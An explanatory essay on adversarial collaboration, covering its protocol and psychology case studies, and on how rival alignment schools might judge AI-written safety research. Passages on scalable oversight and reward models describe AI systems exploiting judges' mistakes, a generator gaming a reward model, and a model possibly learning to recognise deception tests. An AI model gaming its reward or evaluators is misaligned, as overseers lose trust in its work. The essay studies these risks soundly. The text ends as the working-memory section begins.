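# Adversarial collaboration between rival theories, and its use for judging AI-produced alignment research

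## What an adversarial collaboration is, and why alignment research might need one

An adversarial collaboration is a joint research project in which people who disagree settle on a test, and on how to interpret it, before they see the result. They design the study together, often with a supervising colleague whom both sides trust, and publish the outcome jointly whatever it is. Researchers have used the method on disputes about goal setting, regret, loss aversion, parapsychology and consciousness, but it remains rare. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) found eighteen projects, one of which had ended in separate papers, though they expect that they missed some. AI systems have begun to produce research on how to make AI safe, and the people who would have to judge that research disagree about what good work looks like. Adversarial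 collaboration might suit this newer dispute too.

In a scientific dispute, a researcher usually publishes a finding, a critic publishes a comment, the author replies, and the critic may add a rejoinder. Each side writes alone, after the data are in, and chooses which of the other's arguments to answer. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who named adversarial collaboration, calls this "angry science" in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. He complains that critics tend to summarise their target in caricature, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position wrong, while hardly anyone concedes anything in reply. Such an exchange can run for decades because neither side has to state what would count against its own view.

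Preregistration already provides part of a remedy. Researchers publish a dated record of their predictions, methods and criteria before they analyse their data, so they cannot quietly try ten analyses and report only the one that worked, or claim to have predicted a result that surprised them. But they still choose their own definitions. A psychologist who wants to show that one political camp is more prejudiced than another must decide which answers to which questions count as prejudice, and registering a slanted choice does not correct it. *Keep your enemies close*, a 2022 paper by Cory Clark and colleagues, gives as its main argument for adversarial collaboration that open-science rules cannot stop scholars from cherry-picking definitions that shield a favoured theory. Isch and colleagues add that even a large experiment covering many conditions may measure the wrong things if nobody on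 the design team has an interest in the rival view.

### The parts, and the bias each one checks

The proponents are the researchers who defend the theories or positions under test. An adversarial collaboration needs proponents on both sides from the design stage, because bias enters there. According to Kahneman, when theorists think through possible experiments, their intuition steers them to the ones likely to support their theory, so they can favour it without hiding bad results. An opponent pushes for the experiments they would have passed over, and can object when someone misdescribes his own theory.

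A neutral arbiter or team runs or supervises the test. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out a protocol in which the arbiter referees disagreements over design, controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. This guards against proponents who handle the data, or remember their own promises, in a self-serving way. Arbiters have biases too. One told Isch and colleagues that she had kept herself from knowing which experimental condition was which until she had finished the analysis and written up the results.

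An adversarial collaboration next needs divergent predictions, which are outcomes that one theory predicts and its rival does not. Without them, a proponent can collect results that fit both theories and count every one as support for his own.

The parties also fix beforehand what they will measure, in whom, with which analysis, and how large a difference has to be before it matters. This is meant to limit the bias that comes from flexibility in analysis. Several projects have given the same data set to many teams of analysts, who reached different conclusions and sometimes found effects in opposite directions. Participants in past collaborations recommended a written agreement before the start, to serve "almost as a contract".

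The last part is an agreement on how to read each possible outcome, including the unwelcome ones. Kahneman explains why this is needed with what he calls the "15 IQ point benefit". A researcher who is asked in advance whether a result would contradict her theory reasons forward from the theory, sees no way to reach that result, and provisionally concedes that it would. Once the result is in, she can reason backwards from it and easily find the small extra assumption that rescues the theory. She then sincerely believes that the test never proved anything. So under the protocol of Mellers and colleagues, participants say beforehand how they would interpret results that go against them, and the arbiter writes down their answers. To allow for hindsight, both sides also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more.

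An adversarial collaboration doesn't guarantee that anyone changes their mind. Of the 29 participants whom Isch and colleagues surveyed or interviewed, about a third reported some shift in belief, a quarter reported none, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results had favoured the opponent. All of them came from projects that had led to a publication or were close to completion, and people who had quit a project did not respond, so the true record is probably worse. Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist who has worked on a collaboration about theories of consciousness, says in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How adversarial collaboration makes better science better scientists* that proponents must agree beforehand that the methods are a good test and that contrary results should change their minds. She leaves open whether people are able to change their minds. Participants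 mostly describe a narrower gain, a better idea of when each side's claim holds.

### An example from a bakery

Suppose two sisters own a bakery whose weekday sales have fallen. Vera thinks people see the queue through the window and walk on, while Jo blames the price rise they made in spring. If each chose her own test, Vera would try a second till on a Saturday, when the queue is at its worst. Jo would halve the price of bread for a week, though half-price bread would sell well whatever caused the slump.

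Together they agree on a test that neither would have chosen alone. They keep prices unchanged for eight weeks and open a second till in four of them. Their bookkeeper, who does not care which sister is right, picks the four weeks by lot and keeps the sales figures to himself until the end. Vera predicts that weekday sales will be at least 10% higher in the weeks with two tills, and Jo predicts a difference of less than 3%. They also write down how they will interpret each outcome. If sales are at least 10% higher, Jo will accept that the queue was driving customers away. If the difference is less than 3%, Vera will give up the queue as an explanation. If the result falls in between, neither will claim a win.

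The agreement also covers an auxiliary assumption, which is a further assumption Vera needs to get a testable prediction from her theory. In this case, she assumes that the second till will shorten the wait. The bookkeeper will therefore time the queue, and the test won't count unless the wait falls by half. Without this condition, Vera would have explained away a flat result by saying that the new cashier was slow.

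A flat result would rule out the queue as an explanation, but it would not prove Jo right. The cause could be the spring prices or something else, such as a new supermarket down the road.

### The alignment problem and its schools

The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue the aims people intend, including in untested situations and on tasks where the system is more capable than the people checking it. Developers train current models largely by rewarding outputs that look good, and a system can learn to produce such outputs without acquiring the intended aim. Evidence is hard to get because, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, small models deliberately made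 to misbehave, or readings of a model's internal states, and then judge how much these reveal about how an advanced system would behave if it could do serious harm.

They judge differently, which is much of why the field is divided into alignment schools. An alignment school is a group of researchers who share a view of what the problem is and what counts as progress on it. One company can contain several schools. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists separate teams for behavioural evaluation, interpretability and scalable alignment within Anthropic.

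The largest school experiments on current models. Its members train a model, measure how it behaves, adjust the training and measure again. Arb Research estimates that this "iterative alignment" work employs more than 500 full-time posts. The school considers research good if it measurably reduces some bad behaviour and the reduction persists on tests the method was not tuned for. Its own members think the measurements need work. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* concedes that present tests capture "relatively surface-level properties" and calls for better ways to gauge how a model would act in high-stakes settings nobody anticipated. Arb Research also lists the assumptions under which the approach would be enough, including that progress is generally smooth, that a model cannot easily deceive people without practice, and that it learns roughly human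 concepts.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model computes internally. Anthropic describes the aim as checking whether a model reaches its benign-looking outputs "for the right reason". Good research here explains the mechanism behind a behaviour well enough to help an auditor find hidden problems or to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers within the school disagree about how useful the results must be in practice. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable features, had done poorly on practical tasks, and gave them lower priority.

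Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. In Anthropic's formulation, R* is the reward a perfect judge would give and R is the reward that fallible judges actually give. If a model is clever enough to predict the difference R − R*, training it on R may teach it to exploit the judges' mistakes, just as a bright pupil with a less intelligent teacher may learn to write answers that earn high marks even when she knows they are wrong. Progress means finding a procedure that turns R into a signal, R′, that is closer to R*. To show that a procedure works, experimenters need a setting where they know the right answers and the supervisor does not. One experiment trained the language model GPT-4 under the supervision of the much weaker GPT-2, so the experimenters could score the result against correct answers they had held back.

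Theoretical and agent-foundations researchers study agents in general. They use mathematics and decision theory to work out what it means for a system to have goals, reason about itself, or let people correct it. For them, progress can be a precise definition of something previously vague, a theorem, or a proof that a hoped-for guarantee is impossible. Good behaviour in today's models impresses them less, since many of them expect the dangerous properties to appear only in far more capable systems. They tend not to accept the assumptions on Arb Research's list. One is that training will not produce a "mesa-optimiser", a model that runs its own internal search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal its trainers intended.

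A result from August 2026 shows how far apart these standards are. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and improved them over many rounds. For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. However, the humans could not revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

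Someone who experiments on current models would see this as a large amount of good research. An interpretability researcher could accept every result and still want to know whether the model had stopped deceiving or had learned to recognize tests for deception. A specialist in scalable oversight might answer that the hard part begins with tasks the benchmarks don't cover. An agent-foundations theorist could say that these systems are too weak to exhibit the failure that matters.

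### Rating what AI systems write

Chen and colleagues picked failures that already had public benchmarks, so that no fallible person would have to decide whether a fix worked. Their project is therefore towards the crisp end of a spectrum that Bowkis and colleagues describe. On a crisp task, such as checking that a proof is valid or that the code for an experiment runs correctly, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper implies, has no clear criteria of success, and competent experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, everyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can define exactly what makes it show one. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

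Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because so much of it consists of reasoning from proxies. Crisp work also includes fuzzy tasks. For example, someone has to decide which benchmarks are proxies for deception, and an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must choose which behaviours to look for.

Where no benchmark exists, someone has to rate the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studies whether AI models can judge AI-written safety proposals. It uses the preferences of experienced safety researchers as ground truth because nothing better is available, even though those researchers often disagree. Besides grading finished work, developers can also use such ratings as the reward when they train the next system to do research.

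The procedure has two stages. First, judges compare or score a stock of proposals, and developers train a reward model, a system that predicts those judgements. In one common version, the Bradley–Terry model, each proposal gets a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers proposal A to proposal B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judges' choices. In the second stage, another model, the generator, writes new proposals. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the generator towards proposals that score well. No person has to read the new proposals.

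Reward models can learn a fair amount of scientists' taste. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a model trained on biologists' preferences between hypotheses was right 69% of the time about which of two they would call more novel, and 62% of the time about which they would call more feasible. The best general-purpose reward model did no better than chance on novelty. Models for single fields only slightly outperformed one trained across fields, which suggests that scientists in different fields share many standards.

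Individual judges can still push a generator toward different ideas. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of the same 2,000 research ideas from two PhD researchers and three language models, and trained a separate reward model for each of the five. The first researcher's reward model correctly ordered 77% of that researcher's pairs. The reward model for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the language models, correctly ordered 54% of the same pairs and 46% of the second researcher's, which is slightly below chance. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, since the reward models for language-model judges also received a literature review. The two researchers were nearly interchangeable as judges, since each one's reward model correctly ordered about 75% of the other's pairs.

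Gu and colleagues then trained generators on these rewards. When each of the three language models compared ideas from its own generator with ideas from a rival's, it preferred its own generator's, and the rival's won at most 37% of the pairs. They did not repeat this cross-check with the human judges. Another of their experiments is relevant to R and R*. The full reward subtracts penalties for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing a study that nobody could carry out. When they removed these penalties and had the generator maximize only the predicted preferences of one judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, Terra preferred the ideas from the full version in 69 of 76 pairs. Presumably the generator had learned to raise the predicted score with ideas that Terra liked less.

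That result is uncomfortable for alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, and reviewers from different schools are likely to miss different things. Suppose a company trains its AI researchers on ratings from people who experiment on current models. It will probably get more and better experiments on current models, along with the kinds of mistakes those people overlook. If theorists did the rating, it would get definitions and theorems. Whoever picks the raters therefore partly chooses the research programme, perhaps without noticing.

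Chen and colleagues already hold their AI researchers to something like preregistration. Each agent writes a short paper on its method before training starts, and the text is frozen before any result appears, so that nobody can make up the rationale afterwards. Judges of fuzzy work don't have to commit to their criteria in advance. A school can read a proposal first and then find clever reasons why its own standards were the right ones to apply. Could rival schools instead set the criteria before the work is written, and keep to them after reading it?

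## Two early joint experiments: goal setting and the Linda problem

Psychologists made agreements of this kind long before there was AI-written research to judge, and they learned how hard such agreements are to keep. The first published adversarial collaboration in psychology seems to have appeared in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1988. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez both studied how goals affect work, and they had reached opposite conclusions about whether people do better when they help set their own targets. Edwin Locke, a colleague they both trusted, mediated, and the three published the outcome together.

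### Does it help to have a say in the goal?

A supervisor can assign a worker a target, or the two can set one together, which researchers call participative goal setting. Latham and Erez both studied how participation affects performance and commitment, meaning how determined people are to reach the goal. In Latham's experiments, participation made no substantial difference to either. Erez had found that people who accepted a goal after discussing it in a group were more committed to it and performed better. If Erez was right, companies lose output when they assign targets without discussion, whereas Latham's results suggested they could do so with little loss.

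Latham and Erez first went through each other's studies systematically. Then, with Locke in the room, they listed every difference in procedure that might explain the conflict. Christopher Castille describes these differences in *It was science at its best*, a retrospective for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Latham had used tasks that mattered in themselves, including people's real jobs. Erez's tasks, such as a simulated scheduling exercise, seemed less important to him, and he suspected that having a say has more effect on people who have little other reason to care. In Latham's participative condition, each person discussed the goal with one supervisor or experimenter, whereas Erez had groups of five or six discuss it. Half of Erez's subjects had also set their own goals before the main experiment, and may have felt misled when they then received much harder ones.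 Erez ran her studies in Israel, a more collectivist society than the United States and Canada, where Latham ran his.

They also found that their experimenters spoke to subjects differently, a detail that published method sections often leave out. Latham's experimenters thanked the subjects, explained which company had hired the researchers and for what, and described the goal as "difficult but attainable". Erez's experimenters told subjects that they had finished practicing and were now to reach a certain score in a certain number of minutes. The three researchers called Latham's way of assigning a goal "tell and sell" and Erez's "tell".

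As they talked, they found more differences. Erez had given only the participative groups instructions meant to raise people's confidence in their own ability, so those groups had received encouragement as well as a say in setting their goals. She had also told subjects to reject goals they disagreed with, and had used a two-phase design to vary how hard the goals were.

Latham and Erez designed two experiments together and agreed to run two more if necessary, and they needed all four. Research assistants ran the sessions. Assigned goals worked as well as participative ones for both commitment and performance, as long as the experimenter used the tell-and-sell approach. The three authors concluded that the instructions were the main reason for the earlier conflict. Task importance, group discussion, cultural values and the two-phase design had little or no effect on commitment or performance.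 Goal difficulty, an earlier self-set goal, the confidence-raising instructions and permission to reject a goal changed commitment but not performance.

A hypothetical example shows how both researchers could have reported their data correctly. Suppose people with a say in their goal produce 50 units, people assigned a goal with a friendly explanation also produce 50, and people assigned one curtly produce 40. Latham compares the first group with the second and finds that participation has no effect, while Erez compares the first with the third and finds that it adds 10 units. Both describe their result as a fact about participation, but their results differ only because their comparison groups were given the goal in different ways.

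An exchange of critiques would probably not have uncovered this, because critics work from the published articles, which mostly left out the instructions. Locke was struck by how many procedures differed between people who supposedly studied the same thing. The joint article also reports the experimenters' own mistakes, which is rare in journals.

The three did not end in complete agreement, and each wrote a separate commentary on the findings. Still, the dispute suited the method. SIOP's retrospective lists the conditions that the authors thought necessary: the parties must be willing to be wrong, must not dislike each other, and must be curious about why their results conflict. It probably also helped that Erez and Latham could both keep their findings, hers that participation works better than a curt order and his that it works no better than a well-explained one.

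### Kahneman's route to a protocol

Kahneman did not know about this study when he worked out his own version of the method. In his lecture, he traces his version to a disagreement about forty years earlier with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They had run a series of successful experiments on how people perceive moving objects, but they disagreed about the role of attention. With a conference approaching, he suggested that they settle the question by experiment. He designed studies that Treisman agreed could count against her theory, and each time the result came out as he had predicted, she explained it away within minutes. After several rounds, she designed a test of his view. He accepted the test, lost, and rejected the refutation just as quickly. He first noticed the "15 IQ point benefit" during these exchanges. They published a paper on the experiments eight years later.

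Kahneman's next attempt was with two friends, Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec. He had published a claim that people regret things they did more than things they failed to do. Gilovich and Medvec then found that old people spend more time regretting what they had not done. Kahneman answered that this sort of regret is wistful and not very intense. The three ran an experiment and found that long-delayed regret is mostly wistful but can be intense, so each of them had been wrong about something. Kahneman then wrote a protocol for what he now called adversarial collaboration.

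Kahneman's project with Ralph Hertwig, a German psychologist, was a harder test of the protocol. Hertwig was a student and frequent collaborator of Gerd Gigerenzer, who had been criticising Kahneman's work for years. Kahneman recalls that he and Hertwig both badly wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other. They chose Barbara Mellers as arbiter because they both trusted her.

### What the Linda problem measures

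The dispute concerned the Linda problem, a well-known puzzle in psychology. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky had told subjects about a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, clever and outspoken, studied philosophy, and as a student cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. Subjects then ranked statements about her by probability. Most thought it more likely that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller at all.

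That cannot be right. Take 100 women who fit the description, and suppose that 10 are bank tellers and that 6 of those 10 are feminists. Anyone who counts feminist bank tellers is counting some of the bank tellers, so the answer can be at most 10. In general, for any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A),

which here gives 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06. Psychologists call it a conjunction effect when people judge the combination more likely than its less likely part. Tversky and Kahneman explained it by representativeness. On their account, people don't work out a probability at all but judge how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each category, and she is more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller.

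Gigerenzer argued that such errors shrink or even vanish when the question asks for a frequency ("how many of 100 women like Linda...?") instead of a probability. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that this depends on the experiment's design. If the same people estimate both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, they can see that one group contains the other, and the error largely goes away. But if different people estimate each number, the average estimate is higher for feminist bank tellers, even with frequencies.

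Hertwig thought the problem was that "and" is ambiguous. A party for "friends and colleagues", for example, is open to anyone who is either. If 60 of the 100 women are feminists, 10 are bank tellers and 6 are both, then "bank tellers and feminists" in this wider sense covers 60 + 10 − 6 = 64 women, so someone who reads the phrase this way can give a high number without making a mistake.

He had evidence for this from Munich, where he had asked three groups of 30 students about 1,000 women like Linda. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists". When he changed the second phrase to "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", the average was 125, so the effect disappeared with the clearer wording. Of the students who got the "and" version, 30% asked, unprompted, whether it meant both or either.

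Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that his subjects had misread it. He explained the Munich result by arguing that "who are" is so restrictive that it pushes people to think about one group inside another. He and Hertwig therefore both expected "who are" to produce no conjunction effect, so testing it could not decide between them. Hertwig then proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", a clumsy phrase that keeps the "and" but is hard to read as "either". He predicted that it would remove the effect. Kahneman accepted the wording as fair but predicted that the effect would remain. He also proposed "feminist bank tellers", which has no connecting word, and expected it to produce an effect too.

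### Three experiments

The three authors designed the first experiment together, and Mellers collected the data. Students at Ohio State University, about 108 in each group, estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one target description, such as "bank tellers" or one of the combined phrases. They also estimated a filler item, "high school teachers". A second profile described James, a rebellious young man from a family of artists, and the targets for him were "artists" and "Republicans".

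The table gives the average estimates for Linda from Mellers and colleagues. An asterisk marks a conjunction effect, meaning that the average for the combined phrase was significantly higher than the average for "bank tellers".

| Wording | Hertwig expected | Kahneman expected | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank tellers" | baseline | baseline | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
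| "and" | effect | effect | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| "and are" | no effect | effect | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| "who are" | no effect | no effect | 34.6* | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, Kahneman was right about "and are", which gave almost exactly the same average as "and". He also correctly predicted that "feminist bank tellers" would produce an effect. Both men were wrong about "who are". None of the combined phrases produced an effect for James, which was puzzling.

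The authors suspected that the filler items had affected the estimates. For Linda, the filler was "high school teachers", which students had put at about 35, well below their estimate of 58 for feminists. For James, it was "unemployed", which they had put at 55, above their estimate of 41 for artists. A high estimate for the filler seemed to bring the two target estimates closer together. The agreement allowed each side one more study, so Hertwig used his to repeat the test without fillers.

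With about 96 students in each group, the effect remained for "and" but disappeared for "and are" and "who are". Hertwig had predicted this pattern for the first experiment. The James profile now produced the same pattern, as did a third profile, Bill.

Kahneman suspected that people analyse an item when they see it alone, but that adding a filler leads them to compare items and go by general impression. He therefore gave each group of about 40 Berkeley students five fillers and had them rank all the items before estimating any numbers. The effect returned with both wordings, "and" and "and are", and for both characters, James and Linda.

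So each man got the result he wanted from the follow-up he proposed. This fits Kahneman's later point that theorists' intuition leads them to experiments likely to support their theories, and here it happened even with an opponent and an arbiter watching.

### The same numbers read twice

Neither man disputed the data. They also agreed that fillers make people compare, and that people who compare are more likely to show the effect. Many students gave estimates for the target and the filler that added up to 100 without being asked to, which was one sign that they were comparing the two. About two thirds did so in the first experiment, but only a third had in Munich. Hertwig thought this might explain why "who are" had produced an effect in Ohio but not in Germany.

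They disagreed about how people think when they compare. Hertwig pointed out that between the second and third experiments the estimate for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the estimates for "and are" and for "feminists" hardly moved. He argued that the fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers without making the combination more attractive, so an experimenter can apparently produce or remove the effect by choosing the right fillers. He accepted that ambiguity had mattered less in the experiments with fillers than he had thought, but said it still explained the result of the experiment without them and might have subtler effects elsewhere. However, the fillers may not have caused the drop in the estimate for bank tellers, because the third experiment also used students from another university and added the ranking task, and either change could have lowered it.

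Kahneman considered the ambiguity hypothesis "conclusively rejected", because in both experiments with fillers a phrase that nobody could misread had produced the same effect as "and". The second experiment had completely surprised him. His explanation was that people normally judge by resemblance, but a single item on its own gives them the chance to think carefully and notice what "and are" rules out. He admitted that he had arrived at this after seeing the data, and named tests that could prove it wrong. If he was right, mildly distracting people should bring the effect back even without fillers, and making them read the items aloud should weaken it when fillers are present.

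Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one of the causes of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that people override their sense of resemblance under some conditions. Mellers and colleagues nevertheless state at the outset that they still do not agree. They count such a project as a success if it produces surprising results, good discussion and new hypotheses to test. This standard is sensible for a working method but lenient for a method of settling disputes, because every project could meet it without ruling out either theory.

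The result of the goal-setting study had also depended on a detail of procedure that neither side had thought important, but that study ended differently. Latham and Erez disagreed about an outcome, namely whether participation improves commitment and performance. Once they knew about the instructions, one statement covered both sets of findings and left little to argue over. Kahneman and Hertwig could also have written a joint statement of when the effect appears, but they were arguing about a mental process, for which an average estimate is only indirect evidence. Each could add an assumption about how fillers change people's thinking and keep the rest of his theory. They had recorded predictions about the wording, but neither had thought to say in advance what it would mean if the answer depended on the fillers.

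### Rules drawn from mishaps

The protocol published with the Linda experiments has eight points, which the authors describe as suggestions that would have improved their own experience. The lecture mentions arguments over exactly what each side had predicted, which is why the arbiter has to keep careful records. Several other rules also guard against quarrels. If the parties disagree about unpublished data, as they might have over Hertwig's Munich experiment, the first joint study should include a replication that both accept. The parties should work fast and to agreed deadlines, because "delay is likely to breed discord". The arbiter has the casting vote on which journal to approach, and should warn the editor that demands for major revisions could create impossible problems for the participants.

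The rules for writing up the results are meant for adversaries who still disagree. All participants sign one article, and the arbiter can write the introduction, the results and any conclusions everyone shares. The adversaries then add separate discussions of a length fixed in advance. An author who wants more room says so in a footnote and tells readers where to find the rest. In an interview with Big Think, an online magazine, Kahneman described this as writing up the results "in two voices". He added that participants have to be willing to accept a draw. He thought an arbiter was needed mainly when relations were tense.

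The article had presented all this as a new method. Locke wrote to correct the authors, and in November 2001 the journal printed an *Erratum* (2001) in which they acknowledged the 1988 study and apologised to Latham, Erez and Locke for not having known of it. Latham and Erez had compared their procedures line by line before designing anything. The 2001 protocol has no such step, and its authors noticed the fillers' effect only after the first results came in. They might have noticed it sooner if they had known of the earlier study. Kahneman continued to use the method, most recently in a dispute about income and happiness.

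### The replication of 2021

Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues in Hong Kong repeated the test with a preregistered plan and a much larger sample (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). They recruited 1,032 people online in four groups of roughly 258. Each group saw one description for Linda (feminists, bank tellers, "and" or "and are") and the matching one for James. The team left out fillers because they invite comparison, so the study matches the second 2001 experiment, in which "and are" had removed the effect.

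This time the effect for Linda persisted. People estimated an average of 9.9 bank tellers, compared with 18.8 for the conjunction worded with "and" and 19.6 for the one worded with "and are". Both differences from 9.9 were about half a standard deviation. The two wordings produced nearly the same estimates. The team's Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, favoured "no difference" between the wordings over Hertwig's prediction by about 13 to 1.

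For James there was no conjunction effect. The average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans, 15.2 with "and" and 15.6 with "and are", so the estimates for the combined phrases were slightly but not significantly lower. The team's explanation is that James seems less like an artist than Linda seems like a feminist. People estimated that 36 in 100 people like him were artists and that 58 in 100 like her were feminists. Earlier research had found the effect to be strongest when one part of the combination seems very likely and the other very unlikely. This explanation fits Kahneman's theory reasonably well, but the team turned to it after seeing the James result, and a proper test would need new profiles chosen for the purpose.

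Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that the Linda result supports Kahneman. It does support the prediction he made before the joint experiments, that "and are" would produce an effect. But it counts against the explanation he added afterwards, that people who see a single item should think carefully and avoid the error, because participants in 2021 saw a single item and still made the error. The result is worse for Hertwig, who had relied on the second experiment as the clearest case of ambiguity influencing answers. Both men may have been explaining a chance result. The three profiles in the second experiment all showed the same pattern, but the same students had answered all three, so they were not independent confirmations.

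Besides chance, differences between the participants could explain the result. The people recruited online were on average 39 years old, and they thought Linda much less likely to be a bank teller than the Ohio students had, which left more room for an effect. Neither Kahneman nor Hertwig co-wrote the replication, so neither had committed himself to its design or to an interpretation of its results. Kahneman had argued in an earlier paper that every replication should be an adversarial collaboration, which he said made him unpopular with replicators.

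Meanwhile, the argument about "and" had gone back to articles and replies. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, argued that many supposed errors come from reasonable inferences about what the words mean. Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, rejected both the theory and the relevance of the evidence for it. In his part of the 2001 discussion, Kahneman had suggested testing more directly how people read the word, by having them mark their interpretation on a Venn diagram. Neither the joint experiments nor the 2021 replication included that question.

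## Later cases in psychology, and collaborations that stalled

Kahneman's dispute about income and happiness concerned a well-known finding of his own. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans, and reported that emotional well-being rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* that happiness rose as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

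### Does happiness stop rising with income?

The two studies measured happiness differently. Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt sadness during a lot of it. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to mark how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average happiness in his data rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, well past $200,000, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain in happiness.

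Kahneman and Killingsworth asked Barbara Mellers, who had been the arbiter for the Linda experiments, to help them find out why they disagreed. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) agreed that both men had tried to measure the same thing, that Killingsworth's method was more sensitive, and that average happiness in his data did keep rising with income. But they also agreed that the plateau was a solid finding and that an adequate study should reproduce it, so both patterns should be present in Killingsworth's data. They therefore proposed that an unhappy minority becomes less unhappy as income rises to a threshold and then stops improving, while the happier majority keeps getting happier.

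They also had to specify where the plateau should start. In the 2010 data it began at or below $90,000, or about $97,000 after inflation, so they compared incomes below and above $100,000. They ranked people by happiness within each income bracket, then compared people at the same rank across brackets. For example, a person at the 15th percentile is happier than 15% of the others in their bracket. The table gives some of the slopes Killingsworth and colleagues found. A higher number means happiness rises faster with the logarithm of income.

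| Position within the income bracket | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th percentile | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Up to the 15th percentile of happiness, there is no statistically detectable rise in happiness with income above $100,000. By the 35th percentile, happiness rises at almost the same rate above $100,000 as below it. At the 85th, it rises faster above $100,000, which none of the three collaborators had expected.

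Each side conceded a mistake. Kahneman accepted that he and Deaton had claimed a plateau for everyone when it applied only to the least happy 15 to 20%. On their survey, people with high incomes scored on average 89% of the maximum for positive feelings, so it could separate the miserable from the rest but could not tell fairly happy people from very happy ones. The joint paper compares the survey to a dementia test, which reveals little about differences in intelligence because nearly every healthy person passes. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, so he missed that the least happy and the happiest departed from the straight line in opposite directions, partly cancelling each other out.

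All these effects are small. The correlation between income and average happiness is 0.09, and median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between households with incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

The project also followed looser rules than the 2001 protocol. The parties collected no new data, and Killingsworth, one of the adversaries, ran the analysis on his own data set. The parties arrived at the main hypothesis early, but the details took "a long time and many versions". Deaton took no part, and according to a note in the article, readers should not assume that he endorses its conclusions.

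The article's subtitle is "A conflict resolved", but Arslan (2024) disputes the resolution in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*. Killingsworth and colleagues took the threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. They fitted separate lines on either side of it without requiring the lines to meet. For the least happy 15%, the fitted lines imply that happiness jumps at $100,000, which the article doesn't mention. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a bend did not fit clearly better than a straight line, and any flattening seemed to begin only after $200,000, where there are few people. When he forced the two lines to meet at $100,000, the change in slope was no longer significant.

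Arslan had only averages for each person, because the raw reports were not public, and he says that more data could still confirm the plateau. If he is right, Killingsworth's original straight line was a nearly complete description, and the compromise conceded more to Kahneman than the evidence supported. Neither adversary had much reason to check whether the plateau was real, because both had accepted it before they started and the explanation they found let both keep a published result.

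### Three theories of working memory

Another group of rivals kept running joint experiments for years. *How Do Scientific Views Change?* (Cowan and colleagues, 2020) describes this collaboration between three laboratories in different countries, each committed to a different theory of working memory. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind while doing something else, such as remembering a phone number while looking for a pen.

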